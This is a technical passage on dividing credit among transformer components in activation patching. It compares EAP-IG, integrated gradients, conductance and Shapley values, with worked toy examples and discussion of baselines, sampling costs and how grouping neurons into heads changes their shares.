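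EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) avoids that computation by interpolating the model's input. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) blend the token embeddings (the vectors that encode the tokens) of the two prompts, run the model on each of m blends, and average the gradient at every internal activation. They multiply this average by the difference between each component's activations on the two original prompts. They score edges, while Li and Subramani apply the same idea to whole heads and MLP layers. With m = 5, five forward and backward passes give the average gradients for the whole model.

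Descriptions of EAP-IG vary. *Beyond Patching* (2026) also describes interpolating between the embeddings, whereas Zhang and Wang describe moving all internal activations along straight lines at once. These calculations differ because attention, normalisation and MLP layers are non-linear, so moving the embeddings along a straight line does not usually move the internal activations along one.

To see what this does to completeness, let aᵢ(t) be component i's activation when the embeddings have moved a fraction t of the way, and let gᵢ(t) be the gradient there. If the components together carry everything that the later layers receive, the chain rule gives

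joint effect = Σ ∫₀¹ gᵢ(t) aᵢ′(t) dt,

whereas

EAP-IG score of i = (aᵢ(1) − aᵢ(0)) · ∫₀¹ gᵢ(t) dt.

The score treats the activation as moving at constant speed. Its error is the covariance between the gradient and the activation's speed along the route, and the scores are complete only if these covariances sum to zero. This sum is guaranteed to be zero for the embeddings, which move at constant speed, but not for heads or neurons.

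Using the exact term ∫ gᵢaᵢ′ dt instead restores completeness. Lundstrom and colleagues discuss this quantity under the name conductance. It is a path method, but it follows the bent path of the activations, which can cause a different problem.

Suppose a layer has two neurons with a₁(t) = 4t(1 − t) and a₂(t) = t, and the output is a₁a₂. Neuron 1 is zero on both real prompts (t = 0 and t = 1) and active only on blends of them. The output is zero in both runs, so patching either neuron, or both, doesn't change it.

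| Method | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line between the layer's activations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| EAP-IG | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Conductance | −2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

EAP-IG credits neuron 2 with an effect it could have only if neuron 1 were active. Conductance produces shares that add up to the correct total, but it assigns −2/3 to a neuron whose activation is the same in both runs.

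### What EAP-IG is good for

EAP-IG is useful for finding circuits, although it does not divide a joint effect. Hanna and colleagues scored the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small on six tasks, used the scores to select circuits, and corrupted every edge outside each circuit to see whether the model's behaviour survived. EAP-IG's circuits preserved the behaviour at least as well as those from attribution patching on every task. For subject-verb agreement, attribution patching's circuits failed completely when they had fewer than 1,000 edges.

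Part of the advantage is that EAP-IG still works when the gradient at the clean input is zero. This happens when the output measure is the divergence between the patched model's predictions and the clean model's, which is at its minimum in the clean run. Attribution patching then gives every edge a score of zero, but EAP-IG uses gradients at blended inputs, which are non-zero.

EAP-IG's advantage does not come from estimating single effects better. Its scores were not consistently closer than attribution patching's to the measured effects of patching one edge, and its ranking of all the edges agreed less well with the measured ranking. This is less surprising given that all the activations change together in EAP-IG, so adding more points along the line does not bring the scores closer to single effects.

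The points in the middle of the route may not matter much either. Hanna and colleagues also tested averaging just two gradients, one from the clean run and one from the corrupted run. EAP-IG beat this method only on subject-verb agreement. For components in one layer, the two-gradient average gives complete shares whenever F is quadratic, and it gives 1/2 and 1/2 in both toy cases. It uses no blended prompts, so it avoids the problem of bent routes.

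The results in *MIB* likewise show no advantage for the complete version in circuit finding. Interpolating the input scored at least as well as interpolating layer by layer in 10 of 11 combinations of model and task, on a measure of how well circuits of various sizes preserve performance.

### Changing the route to avoid flat regions

In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that the straight line is a poor route because the gradient is close to zero along parts of it. For one edge in the IOI task, they found this in the first and last fifths of the line. They call such stretches saturation regions and say they make the scores unreliable.

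Zhang and colleagues' method, EAP-GP, starts at the clean activation. Each step moves in the direction that most quickly reduces the squared difference between the current output and the output for the corrupted activation. The method then multiplies the total change in activation by the average gradient at the points it visited. They report improvements of up to 17.7% in how faithfully circuits of equal size reproduce the behaviour, in tests on six datasets and three sizes of GPT-2.

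When dividing an effect, however, the integral should add nothing over a flat stretch, because the output does not change there. Avoiding flat stretches can inflate the score. Suppose the output stays at 0 until a single component has moved a fifth of the way, rises steadily to 1 at four fifths, and then stays there. The slope is 5/3 in the middle and 0 elsewhere. Averaging the slope over the whole line gives 1, the correct effect, but averaging it only over points in the middle gives 5/3.

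A path method multiplies each gradient by the change in activation at that step. EAP-GP multiplies every gradient by the total change instead, so its scores may not be complete when the route bends or changes speed. Its update rule also does not guarantee that the route ends at the corrupted activation, since many activations can produce the same output. The representation theorem for additive methods does not cover EAP-GP, because the theorem assumes the same routes for every function and EAP-GP's route depends on the model.

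### Is the straight line the only reasonable route?

Sundararajan and colleagues argued in two steps that it is. They first used Friedman's theorem that only path methods satisfy completeness, additivity and dummy. For neural networks, this step also requires the axiom of non-decreasing positivity. Lundstrom and colleagues leave open whether, without that axiom, every method that satisfies the other three is still an average over paths, including paths that double back.

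The second step was a proof that the straight line is the only single route that preserves symmetry. If component i gets ahead of component j anywhere on a route, one can construct a function that is symmetric in the two but changes only during that stretch, so they get unequal shares along that route. The proof has a gap, because symmetry applies only when both components start at the same value and end at the same value. As Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note, a method can follow the straight line in those cases, take another route in all others, and still preserve symmetry. Serial cost sharing does this, since its route leaves the straight line only when the components' changes differ in size.

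Even a correct proof about single routes would not rule out averages of routes, such as Shapley-Shubik, which Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge satisfies the same axioms. They compare the two methods on min(x₁, x₂) when x₁ rises from 0 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients credits component 1 with the whole effect of 1, because x₁ is always the smaller input along the straight line. Shapley-Shubik gives each component 1/2. They call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective". In a patching experiment, corrupting component 2 alone would destroy the entire effect, so integrated gradients can give zero credit to an indispensable component.

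Lundstrom and Razaviyayn replaced the flawed argument with four characterisations, each of which proves that integrated gradients is the only method with certain properties. (They use linearity, which is additivity plus the rule that doubling a function doubles its shares.)

- **Symmetry and affine scale invariance.** Among methods that follow a single forward route, only the straight line has both properties. Scale invariance lets us stretch any problem until every component moves from 0 to 1, and symmetry then forces them all to move together.
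- **Average-cost pricing.** Only integrated gradients combines this with linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity.
- **Symmetric monotonicity.** If the slope of F in xᵢ is nowhere greater than the slope of G in xⱼ, then component i's share of F per unit of change must not exceed component j's share of G per unit. Only integrated gradients combines this with linearity, completeness and dummy.
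- **Division of monomials.** For a product of powers, each component gets credit in proportion to its exponent, so x₁²x₂ divides 2 to 1. A continuity condition extends the rule to every function with a convergent Taylor series.

The last three each rely on a property that someone who prefers Shapley values has no reason to accept. Shapley-Shubik violates average-cost pricing. Symmetric monotonicity and completeness together imply average-cost pricing, because a function of the total has the same slope in every component. The monomial rule just states what integrated gradients does to monomials. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn defend it with the example x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, where they call an equal split "naive". But the product is zero if either factor is zero, so an equal split is reasonable if the question is which components are necessary for the effect. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also doubt that any single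 method is best, and suggest using the properties to judge when integrated gradients is preferable.

Sun and Sundararajan avoid these contested properties by restricting F to the functions on which integrated gradients and Shapley-Shubik agree, which are sums of a multilinear function and one-variable functions. For these functions, exactly one method satisfies additivity, dummy, affine scale invariance, anonymity (relabelling the components does not change their shares) and a rule against negative shares for variables that never lower the output. It splits each interaction term equally among its members. The values of a multilinear function at the corners determine it everywhere, so ordinary patching would be enough to calculate the shares.

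Sun and Sundararajan show that uniqueness fails outside this class, and transformers generally fall outside it because of attention and normalisation. Integrated gradients and Shapley-Shubik are still related. If an experimenter split every component's change into many small steps and applied all the steps in random order, the resulting paths would cluster around the straight line, and for well-behaved functions the average shares would approach those of integrated gradients.

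### The argument from changes of basis

Another argument for the straight line starts from the fact that we can describe a layer's activation vector with any set of axes. If we rotate the axes so that one points from the corrupted activations to the clean ones, the two runs differ only in that coordinate, so it should get all the credit. Among path methods and their averages, the argument goes, only the straight line meets this requirement.

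We can test the claim with the function F = s · e^(−r²), where s is the distance travelled in the direction of the clean activations and r is the distance from the direct line. Let S be the length of that line, so the joint effect is S. The credit for movement in the direct direction is ∫ e^(−r²) ds, and by completeness the sideways directions together get the rest:

S − ∫ e^(−r²) ds = ∫ (1 − e^(−r²)) ds.

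If every neuron moves only towards its clean value, s increases whenever any neuron moves. The total sideways credit is then positive on every route that leaves the line, so averaging over routes cannot cancel it. The claim is therefore correct, but the proof has to use the sum over all sideways directions, because a single direction can get negative credit on some routes.

However, the requirement is not entirely neutral. A coordinate with the same value at both ends must get no credit, whatever the axes, which amounts to requiring that the route never leave the line. The requirement also excludes Shapley values only if we keep the routes from the old axes. If we recalculate Shapley values with the new axes, only one coordinate changes, and it gets all the credit.

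The advantage of integrated gradients is that it produces a single average gradient vector, from which we can calculate the shares for any choice of axes.

That matters when researchers want to credit arbitrary directions in the residual stream. It matters less for heads, because rotating the axes within one head's output leaves that head's share unchanged on any fixed route, and credit given to axes that mix several heads doesn't measure any one head's contribution. Neurons also have natural axes, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately.

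### States that no patching experiment visits

As the example of x₁ + x₂ + x₁(1 − x₁)x₂ showed, slopes between the corrupted and clean values can change the shares without changing any patching result. There is no limit to how far they can move the shares. Consider

F = x₁ + x₂ + 30x₁²(1 − x₁)x₂(1 − x₂).

The last term is zero whenever either component is fully corrupted or fully clean. Patching each component alone therefore gives 1 and patching both gives 2, so no interaction is visible. Moving one component gradually while the other stays at either end wouldn't show the interaction either.

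On the straight line, the slopes are

∂F/∂x₁ = 1 + 30(2t² − 5t³ + 3t⁴) and ∂F/∂x₂ = 1 + 30(t² − 3t³ + 2t⁴).

The integral of the first bracket is 2/3 − 5/4 + 3/5 = 1/60, and that of the second is 1/3 − 3/4 + 2/5 = −1/60. Component 1 therefore gets 1.5 and component 2 gets 0.5. If we replace 30 with any number c, the shares become 1 + c/60 and 1 − c/60. With c = 120 they are 3 and −1. By changing c, we can produce any division that sums to 2 without changing the patching results.

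The same problem can arise from a routine choice of where to patch. Suppose a neuron's activation function squares its positive inputs, so that an input x₁ gives an output u = x₁². Overwriting either with its clean value has the same effect on the model. But if F = x₁²x₂ = ux₂ and all three variables change from 0 to 1, the neuron's share is 2/3 when we interpolate its input and 1/2 when we interpolate its output. The shares differ because the activation function turns a straight path in x₁ and x₂ into a curved path in u and x₂. Shapley values calculated from full patches would be 1/2 in both places.

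It is unclear how much this matters in language models. The two-gradient average works well in GPT-2 small, which suggests that intermediate slopes often add little to the search for circuits. But the IOI edge that Zhang, Dong and colleagues examined had slopes near zero at both ends and larger ones in between, so nearly all of its credit would come from states that neither prompt produces.

Shapley values have a related weakness because they require combining some features from one input with others from another. Sundararajan and colleagues worry that these combinations may be unlike anything the network processed in training. Blends of two activations may be equally different from what it processed then.

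### Choosing the corrupted activations

Every path method divides the difference between two states, so the shares depend on the starting state, called the baseline in machine learning. For image networks, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and that the network scores near zero, such as a black image. But with a black baseline, a black pixel never changes, so it gets no credit. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that this is a problem if the picture shows a blackbird.

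In patching, the baseline is usually another prompt, which contains a different signal. A head with the same activation on both prompts gets a share of zero, even if the behaviour relies on it. In the IOI task, heads that detect the repeated name have nearly the same activation on both prompts when the corrupted prompt only swaps the names, so their shares stay near zero even when the gradient is integrated.

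The baseline also determines the size of the effect to be divided. In the gender-bias task of Hanna and colleagues, GPT-2 small's logit for the stereotyped pronoun is 0.88 higher than its logit for the opposite pronoun on the clean prompts. On the corrupted prompts, which replace the profession with "man" or "woman", it is 3.22 lower. The joint effect is therefore 4.10, and nearly four fifths of it comes from the corrupted prompts. A head with half of the joint effect would have a share of 2.05, more than twice the 0.88 bias that the experiment was meant to explain.

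One remedy is to average the shares over many baselines. Lundstrom and colleagues show that a modified form of completeness then holds, with the shares summing to the clean output minus the average output over the baselines. The shares then depend on which prompts go into the average instead of on one corrupted prompt. If the path instead starts from the average activation, the shares in successive layers would divide different totals, because one layer's average activations do not generally produce the next layer's in a non-linear network.

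## Shapley values: averaging over the orders of patching

Integrated gradients can credit components for what a model does at blended activations that neither prompt produces. Shapley values avoid this because they use only full patches. Integrated gradients divides the effect for F = x₁ + x₂ + 30x₁²(1 − x₁)x₂(1 − x₂) into 1.5 and 0.5. The Shapley values are 1 and 1, the same as the two single effects.

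### The patching game

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and, for each group of players (a coalition), a number that measures what the group achieves together. In the patching game, the players are the n components in N, and the number for coalition S is v(S).

If each component again gets credit for the change at its own step, the Shapley value of component i is its average credit over all n! orders of patching:

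φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all sets S that do not contain i

The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which the components before i are exactly the members of S. Those members can be arranged in |S|! ways, and the components after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways.

The toy cases have only two orders each. The table lists the credits of components 1 and 2.

| Order of patching | F = min(1, x₁ + x₂) | F = x₁x₂ |
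|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 2, then 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Average | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

With two players, each player's Shapley value is the average of its denoising and noising effects. So the even splits given earlier for heads of GPT-2 small were Shapley values for a game between each head and its bypass.

The denoising and noising effects have much less weight when there are more players. All the coalitions of a given size share a total weight of 1/n, so with 144 heads, each of the two effects has a weight of 1/144. The rest of a head's Shapley value comes from coalitions that one-at-a-time patching never tests.

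### An equal split of every interaction term

The expansion of v into interaction terms shows what the averaging does. The piece for a set T equals m(T) when every member of T is clean, and zero otherwise. In any order, the member of T that comes last completes the set and collects all of m(T). Each member comes last equally often, so each gets an average of m(T)/|T|. Adding up the pieces gives

φᵢ = Σ m(T)/|T|, summed over all sets T that contain i.

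When any one of three heads is enough, each single term is 1, each pair term is −1 and the triple term is 1. Each head belongs to two pairs and gets its own single term, half of each pair term and a third of the triple term, so its Shapley value is 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/3 = 1/3.

Shapley proved in 1953 that no other method satisfies completeness, additivity, dummy and symmetry for every v. His proof splits v into the same pieces. In the piece for T, components outside T change nothing, so their shares are zero by the dummy axiom. The members of T are interchangeable, so their shares are equal by symmetry, and each is m(T)/|T| by completeness. By additivity, each component's share for v is the sum of its shares for the pieces.

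The symmetry axiom applies to each piece of v, even when no two components are interchangeable in the model as a whole. For instance, swapping a name mover and an S-inhibition head would change v, but the piece for their joint term is zero unless both are clean, so the two heads are interchangeable within that piece. Patching measures the size of the joint term, but the equal split between the heads comes from the axiom.

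Without symmetry, a researcher could always patch earlier layers first, which would give each interaction term to its member in the latest layer. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) applies a fixed order to x₁x₂x₃, which gives the last component 1 and the other two 0. The paper uses this example to refute a claim by the developers of SHAP, a popular tool for explaining predictions, that symmetry follows from other axioms.

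The choice of weights can greatly change the credit given to real heads. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* measured all 1,024 coalitions of ten IOI heads. Depending on which of the other nine were present, adding name mover 9.6 changed the logit difference by anything from −1.21 to about 0.19, and adding S-inhibition head 8.6 changed it by 0.32 to about 1.82. Any weighting of the orders, including the one used for the Shapley value, gives a head an average credit within its range, and every number in the range comes from some weighting, so the choice of weights can even change the sign of head 9.6's credit.

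Dropping the dummy axiom instead allows methods that take far less computation. *Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) compares the Shapley value with other rules, including equal surplus, which gives each component its single effect plus an equal share of what remains of the joint effect after subtracting all the single effects. For 144 heads, this needs only 146 measurements. But if v = x₁x₂ and a third head does nothing, equal surplus still gives each of the three heads 1/3.

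### What an absent component does

Shapley's theorem applies to any v, however a researcher defines it. A component outside the coalition must still have some activation, and different choices give different games. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that this undermines the appeal to uniqueness, because each game has its own Shapley values. They study the input features of a model and compare three definitions of absence:

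- **One baseline.** Absent features take their values from a fixed reference input.
- **Random baselines.** The researcher draws reference inputs from a distribution and averages the results.
- **Conditional expectation.** The researcher averages the model's output over the data points that match the present features.

However v is defined, the Shapley values satisfy the four axioms for v. Sundararajan and Najmi examine which axioms also hold for the model's output function. With a single baseline, all four hold, along with affine scale invariance and demand monotonicity, and no other method has all these properties. With random baselines, additivity, dummy and demand monotonicity still hold, but symmetry holds only if the baseline distribution treats the features alike. With conditional expectations, additivity, dummy, symmetry and demand monotonicity can all fail.

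Their example of a dummy failure is a model that computes y² and ignores x. At one very rare data point, x and y are both 5. Elsewhere x is always 1, and y is 1 or 2 equally often, so the average output is about 2.5. Selecting the data where x is 5 leaves only the rare point, which raises the average to 25. Selecting the data where y is 5 does the same. Each feature therefore gets half of the 22.5 increase, although the model never uses x. Patching avoids this problem because the experimenter overwrites activations directly instead of selecting prompts that produce them.

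The other two definitions correspond to familiar kinds of ablation, which means switching a component off. Zero ablation sets the component's activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to an average over many prompts. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes these as the two standard options. Both use one baseline, as does patching from a single corrupted prompt. Resampled ablation uses random baselines, since it takes activations from randomly chosen prompts.

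Suppose a model multiplies the activations of two neurons. On the prompt of interest the activations are 3 and 2, so the output is 6. On half of the reference prompts they are 1 and 0, and on the other half they are 3 and 4. The shares are as follows.

| Activations of absent neurons | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Effect divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Mean (2 and 2) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both from one random prompt | 1 | −1 | 0 |
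| Each from its own random prompt | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Mean ablation gives neuron 2 nothing because its activation already equals the mean. Resampling both neurons from one prompt leaves no net effect to divide, since the output on the reference prompts is 0 or 12 and also averages 6. Drawing the two activations separately breaks the correlation between them and changes the average. (The last row matches mean ablation only because this output is a simple product.)

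The rows measure different things, so they aren't competing estimates of one true share. Zero is the hardest baseline to defend because many components never produce it. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) uses mean outputs instead, to preserve the average signal that later layers receive. A corrupted prompt is a better baseline for explaining a specific contrast, such as why the model answers "Mary" and not "John".

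### Cutting each patch into small steps

Shapley values consider each component only as fully patched or not patched at all. Suppose F = x₁²x₂ and patching changes each component from 0 to 1. Neither patch has any effect alone, so each component gets 1/2. Integrated gradients gives them 2/3 and 1/3, in proportion to their exponents. The exponents don't affect the Shapley values because each component is only evaluated at 0 or 1.

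The two methods meet if we cut each component's change into m equal steps, treat every step as a player, and add up the credits of each component's steps. With m = 2 there are four steps, and the two components can alternate in six ways:

| Order of steps | Credit of component 1 | Credit of component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 1, 2 | 3/8 | 5/8 |
| 1, 2, 2, 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 2, 1, 1, 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
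| 2, 1, 2, 1 | 7/8 | 1/8 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 7/12 | 5/12 |

For larger m, we can generate a random order by giving each step its own random time between 0 and 1. At time q, each step has happened with probability q, so each component has moved about a fraction q of the way. The typical deviation from q is √(q(1 − q)/m), which at the halfway point is 0.5 for m = 1 and 0.05 for m = 100. With many steps, nearly every order stays close to the straight line. Each step by component i changes F by about 1/m times the slope in xᵢ, and these changes add up to the integral that defines integrated gradients.

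In the example, the average of x₁² at time q is q² + q(1 − q)/m. Integrating this over q from 0 to 1 gives component 2's share, 1/3 + 1/(6m). Component 1 gets 2/3 − 1/(6m), which is 1/2 for m = 1, 7/12 for m = 2 and 0.65 for m = 10.

Sundararajan and Najmi sketch the general argument, and Belahcen and Mussard prove it for the division of each interaction term, if the term varies smoothly as the components move. In a similar example, Belahcen and Mussard treat the straight-line shares as the ground truth and call the difference between them and the ordinary Shapley values an irreducible bias. But that test makes sense only if patches ought to be divisible. If the question is only about two prompts, there is no obvious reason to prefer m = 100 to m = 1, and small steps make the result depend on blended activations again.

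The number of steps can affect practical conclusions. When Belahcen and Mussard explained how changes to 138 loan applications raised a model's credit score, the two versions ranked the changed features differently in 17 cases.

### How many runs it takes

Computing exact Shapley values for n components requires evaluating v for all 2ⁿ coalitions. There are 1,024 coalitions for ten heads, about 67 million for the 26 heads of the full IOI circuit, and about 2 × 10⁴³ for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small.

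Researchers therefore sample orders at random. All orders share two runs, one with no heads patched and one with all heads patched, so each order of 144 heads takes 143 new runs. Each order gives one credit for each head. Averaging a head's credits over M orders gives an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value, with a standard error of σ/√M, where σ is the standard deviation of the head's credit across orders.

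If σ is 0.5 in units of logit difference, 100 orders, or about 14,300 runs, give a standard error of 0.05. That is precise enough to measure a head with a share of 1, but not to rank heads with shares of 0.01 and 0.02. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

A guarantee for all heads at once is much more demanding. If each head's credits lie within a range of width R, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on the error of an average) shows that every estimate is within ε of its true value with probability at least 1 − α when

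M ≥ (R² / 2ε²) · ln(2n/α).

For R = 4, ε = 0.1 and α = 0.05, this requires 6,927 orders, or about a million runs. The bound holds even for the worst possible spread of credits, so the error will usually be smaller.

To average shares over many prompts, an experimenter can draw a new prompt for each order instead of repeating the procedure on every prompt. This also gives the right average because Shapley values are additive. With resampled ablation, the experimenter can also draw new reference activations for each order. Using the same reference activations before and after adding a component usually makes the estimates more precise, because much of the random variation cancels. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* proves a condition under which a similar pairing makes estimates of interactions more precise.

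Checking completeness does not detect sampling error, because the credits along any single order already sum to the joint effect. With integrated gradients, by contrast, a wrong total means that the approximation used too few points.

If no interaction involves more than two components, Shapley values can be computed exactly without sampling. A component's denoising effect includes none of its pair terms and its noising effect includes all of them, so the average of the two effects includes half of each pair term, as the Shapley value does. For 144 heads this takes 290 runs. If interactions involve three or more components, the average generally differs from the Shapley value. When any one of three heads suffices, each has a denoising effect of 1 and a noising effect of 0, so the averages are 1/2 each and sum to 1.5, although the total effect is 1.

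### From brain lesions to experts

Neuroscientists faced a similar problem before interpretability researchers. Damage to one brain region can impair a behaviour that a second lesion elsewhere partly restores, so lesions of single regions can mislead. In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, in which the players are parts of a nervous system or network and the coalition is the set of parts left intact. They tested it on a neurophysiological model and on data from experiments that temporarily deactivated brain regions. Early versions required measuring or approximating the performance of every coalition, a requirement that *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* aimed to remove.

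Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, computed Shapley values for the neurons of a small network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. They sampled 1,000 orders, silenced the neurons absent from each coalition, and measured the game score. Neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value, although silencing it alone, with all 11 of its connections, barely lowered the score. When they computed Shapley values for single connections instead, most of the neuron's importance came from its connection to itself. Cutting only that connection did more damage than cutting any other connection, and more than silencing the whole neuron.

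Fakhar and Hilgetag interpret a Shapley value of 80 as about 23% of the network's score of 337. This is correct only if the network scores zero with every neuron silenced. Otherwise, the values sum to 337 minus the silenced network's score.

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, extended the analysis to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model whose layers each contain eight alternative MLP blocks called experts. They treated the model's 256 experts as the players and excluded absent experts. The values distinguished dominant experts from redundant ones and showed that some experts specialised in particular languages.

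A thousand orders may be enough for a stable result in some systems. *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* compared values from 1,000 and 10,000 orders in a model of brain communication and found a correlation of 1. But the number needed depends on how much the credits vary, so it needs to be checked for each new model.

Other researchers have used attention heads as players. *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) multiplies each head's output by a gate, which is 0 if the head is absent, and measures performance on a task in a given language. A head with a negative Shapley value makes the model worse at that task on average. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) estimates Shapley values in the same way for grammatical phenomena, such as whether "themselves" agrees with "girls". These gates switch heads off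 without fixing the activations of the remaining heads, so later heads recompute their outputs. This differs from the definition of v(S) used here.

### Neuron Shapley

In 2020, Ghorbani and Zou scaled the approach to Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters (the counterparts of neurons in this kind of network). They replaced each absent filter's output with its mean, and v was the network's accuracy. Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference.

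They reduced the number of runs in two ways. First, a network that has lost many filters can't classify anything, so adding one filter back has almost no effect. They therefore began each order with the full network, removed filters one at a time, and set the remaining credits to zero once accuracy fell below a threshold. Nearly all the credit came from networks that were mostly intact, which makes these values closer to averages of noising effects than the formula might imply.

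Second, they mainly wanted to find the top 100 filters, so they stopped sampling a filter once its confidence interval showed clearly whether it was one of them. On a smaller network with 2,976 filters, this method needed fewer than 10,000 samples for most filters, while ordinary sampling needed about 100,000, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.988. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) still uses this kind of estimator. The estimator is better for finding important neurons than for dividing the effect, because estimates based on different sets of orders no longer have to sum to the joint effect.

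### Queries, keys and values

With few players, exact Shapley values are easy to compute. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, divide the contribution of a single attention head among its queries, its keys and its values, the last of which determine what the head copies. Absent players use activations from the corrupted prompt. Three players have eight coalitions, so the share of the queries Q is

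φ_Q = ⅓[v(Q) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(QK) − v(K)] + ⅙[v(QV) − v(V)] + ⅓[v(QKV) − v(KV)].

A simpler game with two players shows how Shapley values differ from the linear scores. In the earlier example, an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.8 while the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 2. The weight adds 0.6 if it changes first and 1.2 if it changes second, so its average share is 0.9. The value adds 0.2 if it changes first and 0.8 if it changes second, so its average share is 0.5. The shares sum to the full effect of 1.4, whereas freezing the weight leaves part of the effect uncredited.

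For v, Saurez and colleagues measure how closely the head's output aligns with a direction that distinguishes the two answers, instead of using the logit difference. The shares therefore divide the head's direct contribution at the last token and exclude its effects through later layers. They use the shares to weight connections between components.

On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, most of the credit for name movers went to their queries, and most for S-inhibition heads went to their keys. The result for name movers fits the known circuit, because the S-inhibition signal arrives at the last token, where the name movers form their queries. But the choice of corrupted prompt could also produce this result. Heads in GPT-2 attend only backwards, so if the corrupted prompt changes only the second name, the keys at earlier positions stay the same, and a name mover's attention to the earlier names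 can change only through its query.

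## Credit across layers and levels of detail

Shapley values depend on which parts of the model the researcher chooses to count as players. A head can be one player or many smaller ones, and an experiment can cover one layer or several. These choices don't change the model, so ideally they would not change how much credit a part gets.

### Merging neurons into a head

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, can score each attention head as a whole or score each entry of the head's output separately, as an "attention neuron". Does a head's share of the patching effect equal the sum of its neurons' shares?

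Suppose a behaviour needs three neurons at once, so that F = x₁x₂x₃, and neurons 1 and 2 belong to the same head. Each neuron comes last in a third of the patching orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, and the head's two neurons total 2/3. If we patch the head as a unit, the only players are the head and neuron 3, and each gets 1/2 because neither has an effect alone. The head's share of the joint effect is now a sixth smaller than its neurons' total was, and neuron 3's share is a sixth larger, although the model is the same.

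The gap can be much larger. If a behaviour needs one head and 100 neurons from one layer, the neurons' Shapley values sum to 100/101, but the layer gets 1/2 when treated as a single player.

The straight-line method gives the head 2/3 whether its neurons are treated separately or merged. Let h be the fraction of the way that the whole head has moved. Then F = h²x₃, whose slope in h is 2hx₃, or 2t² on the straight line, and this integrates to 2/3. Merging the neurons does not change the head's credit for any F, because the slope for moving the head is the sum of the slopes for moving its neurons. Sun and Sundararajan proved that the two methods agree on multilinear functions, but merging turns the multilinear x₁x₂x₃ into h²x₃, which their result does not cover.

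Merging a head's neurons into one component changes the head's share of Shapley credit only through interaction terms that include at least two of its neurons and at least one component outside it. If a term includes k of the head's neurons and r components outside it, the neurons together get k/(k + r) of the term, while the merged head gets 1/(1 + r). These fractions are equal exactly when k = 1 or r = 0, so interactions between pairs never cause a discrepancy.

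In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) study the same choice for the input features of a prediction model. They prove that the two calculations agree if the model is a sum of functions of separate groups and the groups are statistically independent. (Patching doesn't need the independence condition.) They recommend treating groups as the players, partly because it reduces computation. Putting 50 features into 5 groups cuts the number of terms in the Shapley formula by a factor of more than 10¹³.

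Another objection, that summed values are not proper Shapley values for the groups, is correct, but merged values are not proper Shapley values for the neurons either. Each set of shares satisfies the axioms for its own players, and the symmetry axiom divides an interaction differently depending on whether the players are neurons or groups.

Some methods make the two levels agree by design. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) notes that Owen values have this property, unlike Shapley values. The Owen value averages only over orders in which the members of each group come one after another. In the example, this leaves the orders 1-2-3, 2-1-3, 3-1-2 and 3-2-1, and the last neuron in each order gets all the credit. Neuron 3 gets 1/2 and neurons 1 and 2 get 1/4 each, so the head gets 1/2 at both levels. But neuron 3 gets twice as much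 as neuron 1, although the three neurons are interchangeable in F.

Economists worry that agents might merge their demands to lower their bills. *On the Discrete Version of the Aumann-Shapley Cost-Sharing Method* (Sprumont, 2005) studies goods that come in whole units, where the method treats every unit as a player and charges each agent the total for its units. An earlier version, *Aumann-Shapley Pricing* (2004), proves that this is the only method that satisfies additivity, dummy and the condition that agents never profit from merging or splitting their demands. In activation patching, a researcher can change neurons' shares by accident when grouping them into larger components. The equivalent precaution is to keep the smallest units as players and add up their shares, though the researcher still has to decide which units are smallest.

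A group's share can be uninformative even when the levels agree. *Union Shapley Value* (2025) describes a game in which A and B together produce one unit and C and D together produce another. The pairs {A, B} and {A, C} each get 1, whether we sum the members' values or merge the members into one player, even though A and B produce a unit on their own and A and C produce nothing.

### Comparing studies at different levels

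Shapley values depend on which components a study treats as players, so a reader needs to know the players in each study before comparing the values. If one study gives a head 1/2 and another gives its neurons 2/3 in total, the two results may still be consistent.

Linear scores are easier to compare because the scores of the parts add up to the score of the whole. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) splits edges by token position and finds that the signed scores for the positions sum almost exactly to the original edge scores (cosine similarity of at least 0.9999997). If we took absolute values before summing, opposite contributions would no longer cancel, and splitting an edge more finely could raise its total.

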